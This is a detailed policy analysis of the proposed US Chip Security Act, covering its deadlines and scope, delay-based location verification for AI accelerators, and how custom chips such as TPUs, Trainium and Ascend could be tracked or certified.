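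Foundries might still have to hand over information. Huizenga's text would separately let Commerce keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user abroad, and demand the necessary details from anyone involved in its design, manufacture, sale or export. For custom accelerators, that could give the government the serial numbers and delivery records that Google and Amazon don't publish, but only for exported chips.

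The Act also would not direct Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to hardware, or any feature that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a remote off switch. A location check would therefore have to use software or firmware on existing hardware. These limits appear in a list of things that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" Commerce to do. Read literally, that wording does not prohibit Commerce from doing them, and the same list preserves its other export powers. But a company could reasonably challenge a hardware mandate that relied on this Act alone.

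The deadlines all run from the day the president signs the bill:

| Step | Deadline | Date if signed on December 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce starts to assess possible mechanisms | Same day | December 31, 2026 |
| Report to Congress with recommendations | 210 days | July 29, 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | September 27, 2027 |
| Final rule and first requirements | One year | December 31, 2027 |
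| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years | December 31, 2028 |
| Any requirement based on that assessment | Two years after the assessment | December 31, 2030 |

Commerce would reassess stronger mechanisms every year for three more years. A one-year wait for the first requirements is long, given how fast accelerator sales are growing.

The first requirements must also be consistent with Commerce's own recommendations and use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. Whether on-chip checks are ready is disputed, and an official who doubted that they were could accept audits and signed statements instead. The text also allows a waiver when foreign competition makes the requirements too costly for American companies.

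### Three chips under the Act

A TPUv7 in Google's data center in Iowa is subject to US rules because it is in the United States, and its score of 36,912 is far above the threshold. But the Act doesn't cover it, because nobody has exported it and the Act expressly excludes chips on American soil. This would still be true if Google rented the chip to a customer in another country. Google would need a mechanism only if it later sent the chip abroad.

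If Google ships the same TPUv7 from Iowa to its data center in Hamina, Finland, the shipment is an export and the Act applies, even though Google still owns and operates the chip. The existing 3A090 rules generally don't require a license for such a shipment. The Act has no exception for close US partners like Finland, although Commerce could choose a lighter mechanism for them.

Hamina is less than 50 kilometers from Russia, which is a destination of concern. A location check accurate only to a few hundred kilometers could not rule out that someone had taken the chip across the border. An audit could rule this out, and so could a signed statement from Google if Commerce accepted that Google kept secure control of the chip.

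The result is less clear if the TPU goes directly from an Asian factory to Hamina. A Taiwanese-made chip is not subject to US rules just because Google is American, and the October 2023 version of the foreign direct product rule does not cover an ordinary shipment to Finland. Two identical TPUs in the same rack could therefore have different legal status if they took different routes.

An Ascend 910C in Shenzhen may be subject to US rules even though Huawei designs it and SMIC manufactures it in China. This is because SMIC's factories contain American equipment and the chip is staying in a country that the foreign direct product rule covers. BIS has taken a similar view in guidance on Ascend chips. The chip's score of 12,032 is high enough, and it is meant for data centers.

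If Huawei installs an Ascend chip in its own data center, the Act requires nothing because there is no export or transfer. If Huawei sells the chip to another company in Shenzhen, the sale could count as an in-country transfer. The Act would then formally require a mechanism to show whether the chip had been diverted to a destination of concern, even though it was made in one and never left. That requirement would make little sense, and Commerce would have no practical way to enforce it. The performance test applies equally to Ascend and Nvidia chips, but the rest of the Act is written for chips that start with friendly owners and companies that fear American penalties.

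### From a bill in May 2025 to the defense package

The House version of the Chip Security Act dates from May 15, 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a Senate version the same month. AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, reproduces the original House text, which was shorter and stricter. That text gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on covered chips before export. Export license holders would have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

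That first version had no exclusions for foundries or for chips not meant for data centers. It also required Commerce to study ways to verify what a chip is computing and to change how illegally acquired chips work. By June 2026, Huizenga's text had doubled the time limit, allowed mechanisms that do not locate the chip, made the reporting duty something Commerce "may include" in its rule, and dropped any mention of workload verification.

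The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Supporters then tried to attach the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual defense policy bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often add measures to it that might otherwise never reach a vote.

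Huizenga submitted his text as an amendment to the House defense bill on June 28. The House passed the bill 216 to 212, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, and Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) dates the vote to July 22. It is unclear whether the passed bill contains Huizenga's text. The House Rules Committee allowed the House to consider only amendments on an approved list, and Roll Call, which followed the measure through the Foreign Affairs Committee and into the Senate's negotiations, did not mention a House floor vote on it.

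The Senate route is better documented. In mid-July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that the Chip Security Act would be in the Senate manager's amendment, a package of changes assembled by the lawmakers in charge of a bill. The amendment was also to include the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, agreed to include Cotton's version of the Chip Security Act, but the defense bill then stalled until after the November elections.

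China's embassy in Washington objected to the measure within days, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. American industry groups also lobbied against it in a September letter to congressional leaders, led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD and Google. According to Roll Call, the groups said that even the impression of deeper government control over American technology was harmful, and that the bill would undermine American diplomacy by reinforcing a belief that US products cannot be trusted. Google designs custom accelerators and now has an export business to protect.

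On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of chip bills that lawmakers wanted in the defense package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report, does not name the bills. Faisal identifies them as the same three bills and describes Scott's approval as the last one needed. Citing Bloomberg, Faisal also reports that negotiators could release the package within days.

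The Chip Security Act was not yet law on December 5, and the wording of the final package could change its effect on custom accelerators. Roll Call describes Cotton's version as requiring location tracking mechanisms on advanced chips. Faisal describes the measure headed for the package as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". Google and Amazon might have to add a location check to the accelerators they send abroad under the first description, while a reliable count of the chips in each building might be enough under the second.

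## Testing whether a chip can prove where it is

Commerce could accept a location test under the Chip Security Act that uses a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. Whether a chip can pass depends on its security hardware and on who can verify its replies.

GPS is poorly suited to verifying a chip's location because satellite signals often fail to reach chips inside data centers and are easy to fake. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, recommended timing a chip's replies instead. Its 2024 paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, calls this method delay-based location verification.

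### The exchange between chip and landmark

1. During manufacture, the designer gives each chip a unique secret key and records the matching public key. The secret key signs messages. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but cannot forge one.
2. Once the chip is running in a data center, a landmark server sends it a challenge containing a fresh random number, as in ordinary attestation, and starts a clock.
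3. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the register of public keys to confirm which chip sent it.
5. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance, which gives a circle on the map. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

The chip doesn't need a reliable clock of its own, because the landmark does the timing.

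Most accelerators can't manage network connections by themselves. An anonymous design paper with the same title as the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes a setup in which the server's ordinary processor manages the connections and relays messages signed by the accelerator. The processor must not be able to copy the accelerator's key or use it remotely. Otherwise the landmarks could be timing replies from a processor in Malaysia while the accelerator was in another country.

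### From milliseconds to kilometers

Light travels through optical fiber at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200 kilometers per millisecond. The landmark times the journey in both directions, so the calculation halves the result:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 kilometers.

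Real messages take longer than light would on a straight cable. Cables bend, network equipment holds messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. The landmark measures all of this together:

round-trip time = 2 × true distance ÷ 200 + extra delay

Putting that time into the first formula gives:

maximum distance = true distance + 100 × extra delay

The extra delay can't be negative, so the calculated limit is never smaller than the chip's true distance from the landmark. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the limit, so a slow network may prevent an honest owner from proving that a chip is in Malaysia.

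IAPS used measured network times to show how much the delay matters. The true distances here are approximate:

| Landmark and chip | Round trip | Calculated limit | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka and Tokyo | 9.33 ms | 933 km | 400 km |
| Osaka and Shanghai | 48.48 ms | 4,848 km | 1,400 km |
| Seoul and Shanghai | 356 ms | 35,600 km | 870 km |

The Tokyo result only just rules out China, because the nearest Chinese territory is less than 1,000 kilometers from Osaka. The Shanghai result from Osaka shows only that the chip could be in China, which IAPS would treat as a reason to investigate. The Seoul result is useless, since no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometers apart.

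A landmark can improve its result by repeating the test and keeping the shortest time, which contains the least extra delay. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests about 20 measurements in a row. It also suggests that the chip prove its identity while setting up a secure connection, before the timing starts, so this slower step doesn't widen the circle.

How far a regulator can trust the result depends partly on the signal speed used to convert round-trip time into distance. Radio and laser links through air or space are faster than fiber, at about 300 kilometers per millisecond. Using that speed raises the maximum distance for a 10-millisecond round trip to 1,500 kilometers. No signal can travel faster, so the chip can't be farther away than that. But IAPS found from some experimentation that using this limit might leave more than half of the chips whose locations are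 reported truthfully unable to prove that they are near a landmark.

The unsigned design instead has its landmarks time messages among themselves and uses the results to draw a curve that converts delay into distance. The curve gives smaller circles, but about 5% of the observed distances lie beyond it, so an honest chip can look closer than it is. A regulation should state which conversion it accepts, since a result of "within 300 kilometers" could be either a physical limit or a statistical estimate.

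### Accuracy near borders

To detect smuggling, the test only has to show that a chip is outside the prohibited countries. IAPS expected a few landmarks to be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. Parts of Asia and Eastern Europe would need about one per large city or subregion because they are closer to China or Russia.

According to the unsigned design, researchers have located computers to within about 100 kilometers in Europe using 80 landmarks, and with similar precision in the United States using 450. That is precise enough to confirm that a chip is in Malaysia across most of the country, but not to confirm that one is in Finland at Google's Hamina data center, which is less than 50 kilometers from Russia. Ruling out Russia by timing alone would require a landmark very close to the data center to receive a reply within half a millisecond,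 including the time the chip took to respond.

Someone hiding a chip could try to manipulate the timing, take over a landmark or extract the chip's key. Slowing the replies makes the circle larger, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that an implausibly large circle is a warning sign. Faster private connections are a more serious problem because they can make a chip look closer than it would over the ordinary internet. IAPS concluded that the test would probably deter companies that fear getting caught, but that a determined government might defeat it. A register of where each chip should be and more landmarks near risky areas would make cheating harder.

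Honest owners can also fail the test when traffic takes an unusual route. The unsigned design would compare measurements over hours or days and flag a chip only if the suspicious pattern continued.

### What any accelerator needs

Nothing in the arithmetic is specific to a GPU. Any accelerator can take the test if four conditions are met:

- **A unique, protected key.** If every chip of a model shared one key, a reply would identify the model but not the chip. The key must also be hard to extract.
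- **Firmware that answers.** The chip must be able to sign a fresh challenge, and the server must have software to pass the messages on. The firmware also needs protection against replacement.
- **A party that holds the register of keys.** This is usually the designer, because it installs the keys. To check replies independently, an outsider needs the public keys or a certificate from the designer that vouches for them. A tracking rule also needs a record linking each key to a serial number, an owner and an approved site.
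- **Landmarks nearby.** The data center must let their messages through, which firewalls normally block.

A single network of landmarks could serve every designer's chips, but each designer would have to meet the other three conditions itself, so a common standard is needed. Onni Aarne of IAPS said in the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that much of the technology for hardware verification exists, but that governments can't mandate it without precise standards.

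### The H100 prototype and Nvidia's software

Nvidia's GPUs are the furthest along in location verification. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of delay-based verification has worked on the H100. According to Transformer, the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, so the developers didn't have to build their own landmarks. The H100's existing security functions were evidently enough for the basic exchange, but it is harder to stop an owner who wants to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that the H100's protection against reinstalling older firmware is probably too weak, and that new chips might be necessary.

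In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built its own location software. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, a Reuters story, describes a program that would time a chip's communication with Nvidia's servers and indicate which country the chip was in. Nvidia had shown the program privately but had not released it. It would come first to the Blackwell generation, which has stronger attestation features than earlier GPUs. In its announcement, Nvidia stressed that customers would choose whether to install the software, and that the software could read data from the GPUs but not change their settings.

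Nvidia has since released a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. A program on each server collects health data and signed firmware reports from the GPUs. Daily or on demand, Nvidia's attestation service compares each report with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The program's code is open, so outsiders can inspect what it collects.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service has two gaps as a location check. First, Nvidia says in its launch post that the service groups machines by the site where the operator enrolled them, but doesn't mention the timing method it had described to Reuters. A site label supplied by the operator can't show whether the operator is misreporting the location. Second, the service attests only Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs. It can monitor Hopper GPUs such as the H100 but does not attest them, even though the public prototype ran on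 an H100. Leaving out Hopper would exempt millions of GPUs that Nvidia has already shipped.

### Where the cost estimates come from

Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of developing the firmware at under $1 million and the cost of a landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They credit both figures to the 2024 IAPS report, but the report's estimate of under $1 million covers the whole scheme, including several years of maintenance.

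The 2024 report assumed several dozen landmarks at most. It put the cost of each at $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, and called these calculations "extremely tentative". At the top of both ranges, 36 landmarks would cost this much over three years:

36 × ($3,000 + 3 × $6,500) = $810,000

The higher figure matches an estimate that Transformer also attributes to IAPS, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year:

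100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million
500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million

The second calculation assumes more servers and a much higher price per server. Renting capacity from cloud companies, as in the H100 demonstration, might lower the price. Even $12.5 million a year is small compared with the value of the chips. Neither calculation includes the cost of the officials needed to investigate failures.

Extending the scheme to custom accelerators would require firmware work from each designer, but it could use the same landmarks. If the work cost each designer under $1 million, supporting Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's chips would add less than $3 million. That assumes the chips already have suitable keys and security processors. If a chip lacks them, its designer has to change the hardware, and Transformer reports that major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years.

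Estimates of the time required also vary. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that Nvidia might need as little as six months, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the method as highly feasible but estimates two to four years.

### Security hardware in TPU, Trainium, Maia and Ascend

The designers of custom and Chinese accelerators have described various security functions, mostly intended to protect customers' data. A function that protects data may not identify an individual chip. "Ask" in the table marks a point that the documents discussed here don't settle:

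| Accelerator | Documented function | What a signed reply identifies | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | Attestation by the GPU | The GPU | Anyone who trusts Nvidia's certificates |
| Google TPU | Titan security chip, attested TPU servers | The server; ask about each TPU | Google; ask about outsiders |
| Amazon Trainium | Nitro attestation | A rented virtual machine; ask about each chip | Anyone who trusts Amazon's certificate |
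| Microsoft Maia | Encrypted links between chips | Ask | Ask |
| Huawei Ascend | Research prototype with attestation | The accelerator, in the prototype | A remote user who trusts the device's key |

**TPU.** In 2017 Google described Titan, a security chip it designed for its servers. Each chip receives unique key material during manufacture, which Google records in a registry. Google's certificate authority uses the registry to confirm the chip's identity. Titan also checks the firmware that starts the server.

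That gives Google a protected key and a register, but the key belongs to the Titan chip, so a signed reply would locate the server without proving that its TPUs were still attached. Google could solve this by giving each TPU its own key or by having the server firmware securely identify every TPU connected to it.

According to Google's technical description of Private AI Compute, a service it announced in 2025, servers with TPUs must pass an attestation check before they can handle users' data. Google compares the servers' reports with its own internal reference values, so it can verify their software automatically. An outside regulator would need those values, or an auditor with access to them, to repeat the check.

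*Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes a way to link a cloud provider's key with a chip maker's. The researchers built a prototype for virtual machines on Intel processors in Google's cloud. Intel's attestation covers the virtual machine, the cloud provider's certificates cover the server it runs on, and measurements common to both link the two. A similar system for Nvidia GPUs in Google's cloud would combine signatures from two companies, but for TPUs both signatures would come from Google, so the second would add little independent assurance.

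**Trainium.** Amazon's 2022 white paper *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System* describes the dedicated cards and security chip that control its cloud servers. Nitro checks server firmware and prevents Amazon staff from reading customers' data. It can also produce a signed document listing cryptographic fingerprints of the software in a protected part of a virtual machine. Outsiders can check the signature themselves using a certificate that Amazon publishes.

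In 2025 Amazon extended attestation to whole virtual machines, including those with AI chips. This attestation is more open to outsiders than Google's internal check, but it identifies the rented virtual machine and its software, whereas a tracking rule needs to identify the physical accelerator, which stays in the rack when customers change. Amazon also said in 2024 that Trainium2 supports secure communication between devices. That suggests some cryptographic hardware on or near the chip, but a regulator would still have to ask whether every Trainium has a unique key and can sign a challenge from outside.

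In a 2024 technical description of the Maia 100, Microsoft said that the chip encrypts traffic to other accelerators and is suitable for confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it. When Microsoft introduced Maia 200 in January 2026, it said that its Azure cloud manages security and monitoring down to the level of the chip. These functions would be useful to Microsoft as the operator, but they don't prove that an outsider can get a signed reply from a particular Maia chip, because encryption can use temporary keys that don't reveal a permanent identity.

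Microsoft also helped develop Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust inside a chip, which it announced with Google, AMD and Nvidia in 2022. A chip with Caliptra derives an identity key from a unique secret it contains, and the manufacturer can issue a certificate for that key. At startup, the chip measures its firmware and signs the results. The design is meant for data center chips in general, including GPUs and TPUs, and anyone can inspect it.

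Caliptra could therefore provide the common standard that Aarne called for. Designers would still need to add software for the landmark exchange and let a verifier use their certificates. A company's support for Caliptra also isn't evidence that a particular accelerator contains it, so a regulator would have to check each model.

*Ascend-CC* (2024), by Huawei researchers led by Aritra Dhar, describes a confidential computing system for Ascend accelerators. It encrypts the model and its data and uses attestation to confirm which task the accelerator is running. Unlike many earlier systems, it doesn't require trust in the server's main processor. That is useful for location checks, which also need to tie a reply to the accelerator and not just to the server around it.

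*Ascend-CC* is a research prototype, so it doesn't show that the Ascend chips Huawei sells have the same functions enabled. It does weaken the claim that Ascend hardware is inherently incapable of attestation. But a foreign government would still have to trust keys and firmware that Huawei controls.

An accelerator without a suitable key might still be identified by physical characteristics of its hardware. Tee and Happel propose this for GPUs in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, because someone with physical access might extract a stored key. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but the results may not carry over to TPUs or Ascend chips. The verifier would also need to record each chip's fingerprint before anyone had a reason to substitute another chip. Alternatively, an add-on guarantee processor might provide the identity.

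### Is it feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November that when technical safeguards came up in discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes the interview, reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

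Foster has an interest in the bill's success, and his account is uncorroborated, but Nvidia's public statements are consistent with it. According to AI Frontiers, the company had acknowledged by May 2025 that it was technically feasible to develop a system that sends limited data, including a chip's location. Seven months later, Nvidia confirmed that it had built one. The "potentially infeasible" objection is therefore weak for Nvidia's recent GPUs.

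Timing messages to verify location is only partly new. Companies already do it to check which country a server storing their data is in, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Scott Best, an engineer at the chip security company Rambus, told the magazine that the remaining problem of knowing whether the replies are genuine is "solvable with authenticated network connectivity".

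The association's best point is that the technology is untested. A rudimentary prototype and a private demonstration can't show how often a worldwide system would wrongly flag honest owners, or how well it would work against people trying to defeat it. Trade associations want companies to validate the technology at global scale before the law requires it. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, calls this a Catch-22 because the associations oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence against the technology. A trial in a few destinations with a high smuggling risk would provide evidence without requiring every chip designer to take part at once.

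Foster's account concerns only Nvidia, so it doesn't show that Google, Amazon or Microsoft could meet the same requirement with a firmware update. Commerce would need to ask each company about its own chips before setting a common deadline.

### Would it make chips less secure?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that a location mechanism would give attackers a new way into chips used by governments, hospitals and critical infrastructure. A flaw could reveal where sensitive systems are or let an attacker disable them. The center also warned that the original 2025 bill could lead to kill switches, which let someone shut a chip down remotely, because it included a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips work.

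The center compares the proposal with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for law enforcement. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the access system the following year, and the device was never widely used.

CAIS Action Fund replies that a location check doesn't need access to data or control over the chip. The software would confirm a chip's location to within about 50 miles without interfering with its computations. It would use existing attestation functions, and the Act would not direct Commerce to require hardware changes or a kill switch. Data centers that keep their machines off the internet for security could use audits or signed statements instead.

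Nvidia makes a similar distinction for its own products in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which rejects government backdoors but adds that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". That defense fits Fleet Intelligence, which customers can decline to install, but it fits a legal mandate less well because an owner could not remove the software without failing the check.

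The comparison with Clipper is strained because Clipper gave the government a way to read messages, while a timed reply contains none of the customer's data. The concern about new flaws is more serious. Even a small program that answers messages from the internet can have bugs, and a register of chips and their locations would be valuable to a spy or a thief. Open code, a program that can't change the chip's settings and a separate processor for network traffic would reduce the risk but not remove it. Every designer would also have to maintain its own version of the program for as long as its chips were in use.

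Location checks may also make foreign buyers less willing to trust American chips. After American politicians began demanding the checks, China's cybersecurity regulator called Nvidia in to ask whether its products contained backdoors. Foreign buyers may also suspect that more requirements will follow. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and someone would have to verify the license before the chip could connect. An error in such a system could keep a legitimate data center from running, which is more serious than the unnecessary investigation that a mistaken location check can trigger.

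## Verifying custom chips that a cloud company designs, owns or sells

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its previously optional monitoring service. Neoclouds are smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out accelerators. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia also checks customers' sites after shipment to see whether its products are still there.

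Nvidia can impose these conditions because it sells to separate companies and can refuse to supply them. The service monitors only a little over 100,000 GPUs, less than 2% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. But from the location reply of one of those GPUs, Nvidia can learn something that the buyer might have preferred to hide.

Google designs and owns the TPUs in its Singapore data center, and it also runs the building. If a TPU there sends its location to Google, a regulator learns only what Google decides to pass on.

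### What a location reply proves when one company controls everything

If a regulator runs its own landmark servers and the one in Singapore receives a signed reply within a millisecond of its request, the sender is within 100 kilometers of that server, regardless of what Google does. The signature is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the sender holds a key on Google's register. Google could add a spare key to the register, install it in an ordinary server in Singapore and move the real TPU elsewhere.

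It would be even worse for Google to control the landmarks used to verify TPUs, because it would be timing its own hardware. The public demonstration on Nvidia's H100 used servers in Google's cloud as landmarks, which was reasonable for Nvidia's chips.

A regulator could make this kind of cheating harder by collecting the public keys as the chips leave the factory and comparing the number of keys with Broadcom's count of chips delivered. Any key that Google added later would be missing from the regulator's list. This works only if each TPU has its own key, which Google's published descriptions of its Titan security chip don't establish.

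The difference between Nvidia and a cloud company with custom chips is smaller than it may seem. A regulator has to trust either company's register, and Nvidia earns money from a sale even if the buyer later smuggles the chip.

A company's managers and staff can also have different interests. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. If someone at a Singapore data center stole TPUs, location replies could alert Google's headquarters. A check that Google runs on itself can therefore be good evidence that employees haven't stolen chips, but it is poor evidence that the company's leaders are being honest.

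### Reasons to expect honest reports

A hyperscaler has little to gain from smuggling its own accelerators. It bought them to run its own services or to rent out, and it can do both legally in many countries. It also has much more to lose than a shell company that can close after one shipment. Huizenga's text of the Chip Security Act would treat a violation as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows prison sentences of up to 20 years for willful offenses. BIS can also take away a company's export privileges, which could stop it from equipping its foreign data centers.

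The risk of diversion is also lower while the chip stays inside the company, because it never passes to the distributors, resellers and shell companies through which chips are usually smuggled. A stolen TPU is also harder to use than a stolen GPU, because a thief who took only the chips would have to replace the rest of the system. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told investors that a TPU system combines the hardware with system software, compilers and optical networking, according to Haranas.

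These are reasons to believe that Google would report what it knows, but it may not know that a chip is missing. If 100 TPUv7s went missing, they would be worth $1.2 million at Epoch AI's estimated price of $12,000 each. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $51.4 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, as Parekh reported in *AI* (2026). The loss would be about 0.002% of that, far too small for an ordinary financial audit to detect.

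A regulator therefore needs a count of the chips themselves:

chips received − chips sold or destroyed = chips that should be on hand

Google can supply all three numbers, but a regulator should get at least some of them from someone else. Broadcom can report how many chips it delivered. Buyers and recycling companies can confirm what they received from Google, and an auditor can count the chips that remain.

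### The signed statement in the Chip Security Act

Huizenga's text would let Commerce accept periodic signed statements instead of a location check, which Newsroom America describes as the toughest option in the bill. A company using signed statements wouldn't have to tag its chips, although Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the measure, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", according to Faisal.

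A company headquartered in the United States, its subsidiaries, or any other entity that Commerce finds reliable could sign the statement. It must confirm that "all" covered chips are accounted for, so a single missing chip would make it false. It doesn't have to list where each chip is, although Commerce could demand that information separately for its own record.

Commerce must also determine that the company "verifiably certifies" that it maintains continuous and sufficiently secure control, operation, repair and disposal of the chips. Each of these conditions raises practical questions:

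- **Control.** Google can easily show that it controls a building it owns and guards. This is harder if it rents space in another company's data center, where the landlord's staff may have keys to the room.
- **Operation.** A company that leases its chips to someone else, who then runs them, may not meet this condition. Renting out time through the cloud should be less of a problem, because the provider still runs the machines.
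- **Repair.** The text covers repair "to the extent" that the company or its subsidiaries carry it out or directly supervise it. That could mean that they must supervise every repair. It could also mean that unsupervised repairs by a contractor fall outside the condition, which would leave a gap just where chips leave the building.
- **Disposal.** The company needs proof of what happened to chips it no longer uses. A broken chip may be repairable, and a working chip that is too old for a hyperscaler may still be valuable to a smuggler.

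Data centers repair and dispose of more chips than one might expect. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% of them each year. At that rate, a data center with 10,000 accelerators would replace 45 a year, or about 225 over five years. TPUs may fail at a different rate, but if no one keeps records of destroyed chips, someone could report 100 stolen chips as broken without attracting much attention.

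The text is also unclear about foreign companies. Commerce may accept a statement from any entity it finds reliable, but the conditions on control, operation, repair and disposal refer only to US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries. A literal reading could prevent a Finnish cloud company from qualifying, or could let it qualify without meeting the conditions. Commerce would have to settle this in its regulations.

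The option is not limited to custom accelerators. Microsoft, for example, could use it for Nvidia GPUs in its foreign data centers. A few American hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing power, so signed statements could become the usual way to comply, with location checks mainly for smaller and foreign owners.

That division would be reasonable if Commerce audited the statements. Otherwise, the companies with the most chips would face the least independent verification.

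### Inventory reports from validated operators

BIS already requires stricter inventory reporting under its Data Center Validated End User program, created in 2024. The program lets an approved data center abroad receive controlled chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, the operator must keep inventory logs and report to BIS every six months, as Avellar and Grunewald note.

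Ordinary exporters don't have to keep such logs. BIS learns from their license applications and export filings how many chips they have shipped to a buyer over time, but the total doesn't fall when the buyer resells or discards some.

| | Signed statement under the Chip Security Act | Validated data center operator |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Proposed | Existing program |
| Who qualifies | A US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce finds reliable | An operator that BIS has approved |
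| Record | Confirmation that all chips are accounted for | Inventory logs |
| Frequency | "Periodic", with no set interval | Every six months |
| Main condition | Secure control, operation, repair and disposal | The terms of BIS's approval |

A signed statement and an inventory log would work better together. Commerce could require any company that submits a signed statement to attach a log of its chips' serial numbers and sites. An auditor could check that log against Broadcom's delivery records and the company's own log from six months earlier, but would have nothing specific to check in a statement alone.

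Even a six-month reporting cycle is slow. A chip that disappears the day after a report would go unreported for almost six months, and the average delay would be three months if losses are spread evenly over the year. A working location check could detect a loss the same day.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also relies on company reports in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher risk of diversion. Chips going to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if certain reporting requirements are met. The exporter, the reexporter or the company making the transfer within the country must meet them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's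 alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

If Google exports TPUs from Iowa to its own data center in Singapore, it is both the exporter and the exempt recipient, so it reports on itself. The exemption doesn't apply if Google sends them to a Singaporean company instead.

The November rule also amended part 748 of the export regulations, which contains the validated end user program, so anyone relying on its reporting duties should check the current text.

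### Google's first outside sales

Google delivered TPUs to customers' own data centers for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. Ghoshal reported that Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, announced this in July without naming the customers. Alphabet had recorded only a little revenue from TPU orders by then and expected more in 2027. By the third quarter, TPU system sales were "a meaningful contributor" to the growth of Google's cloud business, according to Haranas.

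Several buyers and sales channels have since become public, though none of these reports shows who received the first deliveries:

- **Oracle** is buying the TPUs for its planned cloud service. Parekh, citing The Information, says that the users will be large customers that Oracle shares with Google.
- **Anthropic** has $161.2 billion in five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom, according to Parekh's account of its stock market filing.
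- **OpenAI**, another reported buyer, has advertised for an engineer to lead work on running its models on TPUs.
- **Neoclouds** are another channel. Chen (2026), in *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers*, describes Google's efforts to win over companies that built their businesses on Nvidia's GPUs. Parekh names Fluidstack as one neocloud that runs TPUs in its own data centers.

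Crux AI will also offer TPU systems. Google may not have sold the TPUs in Meta's data centers, because it can place its own hardware in another company's building. A regulator needs to see the contract to know who owns the chips.

The number of owners could grow quickly. Kurian said that Google Cloud had more than 100 significant TPU customers, and that many could expand into buying whole systems. These customers include AI laboratories and financial companies. Each new owner would have its own building, staff, repair contractors and way of disposing of old hardware. Buyers of whole systems would also get the software and networking that a thief with loose chips would lack.

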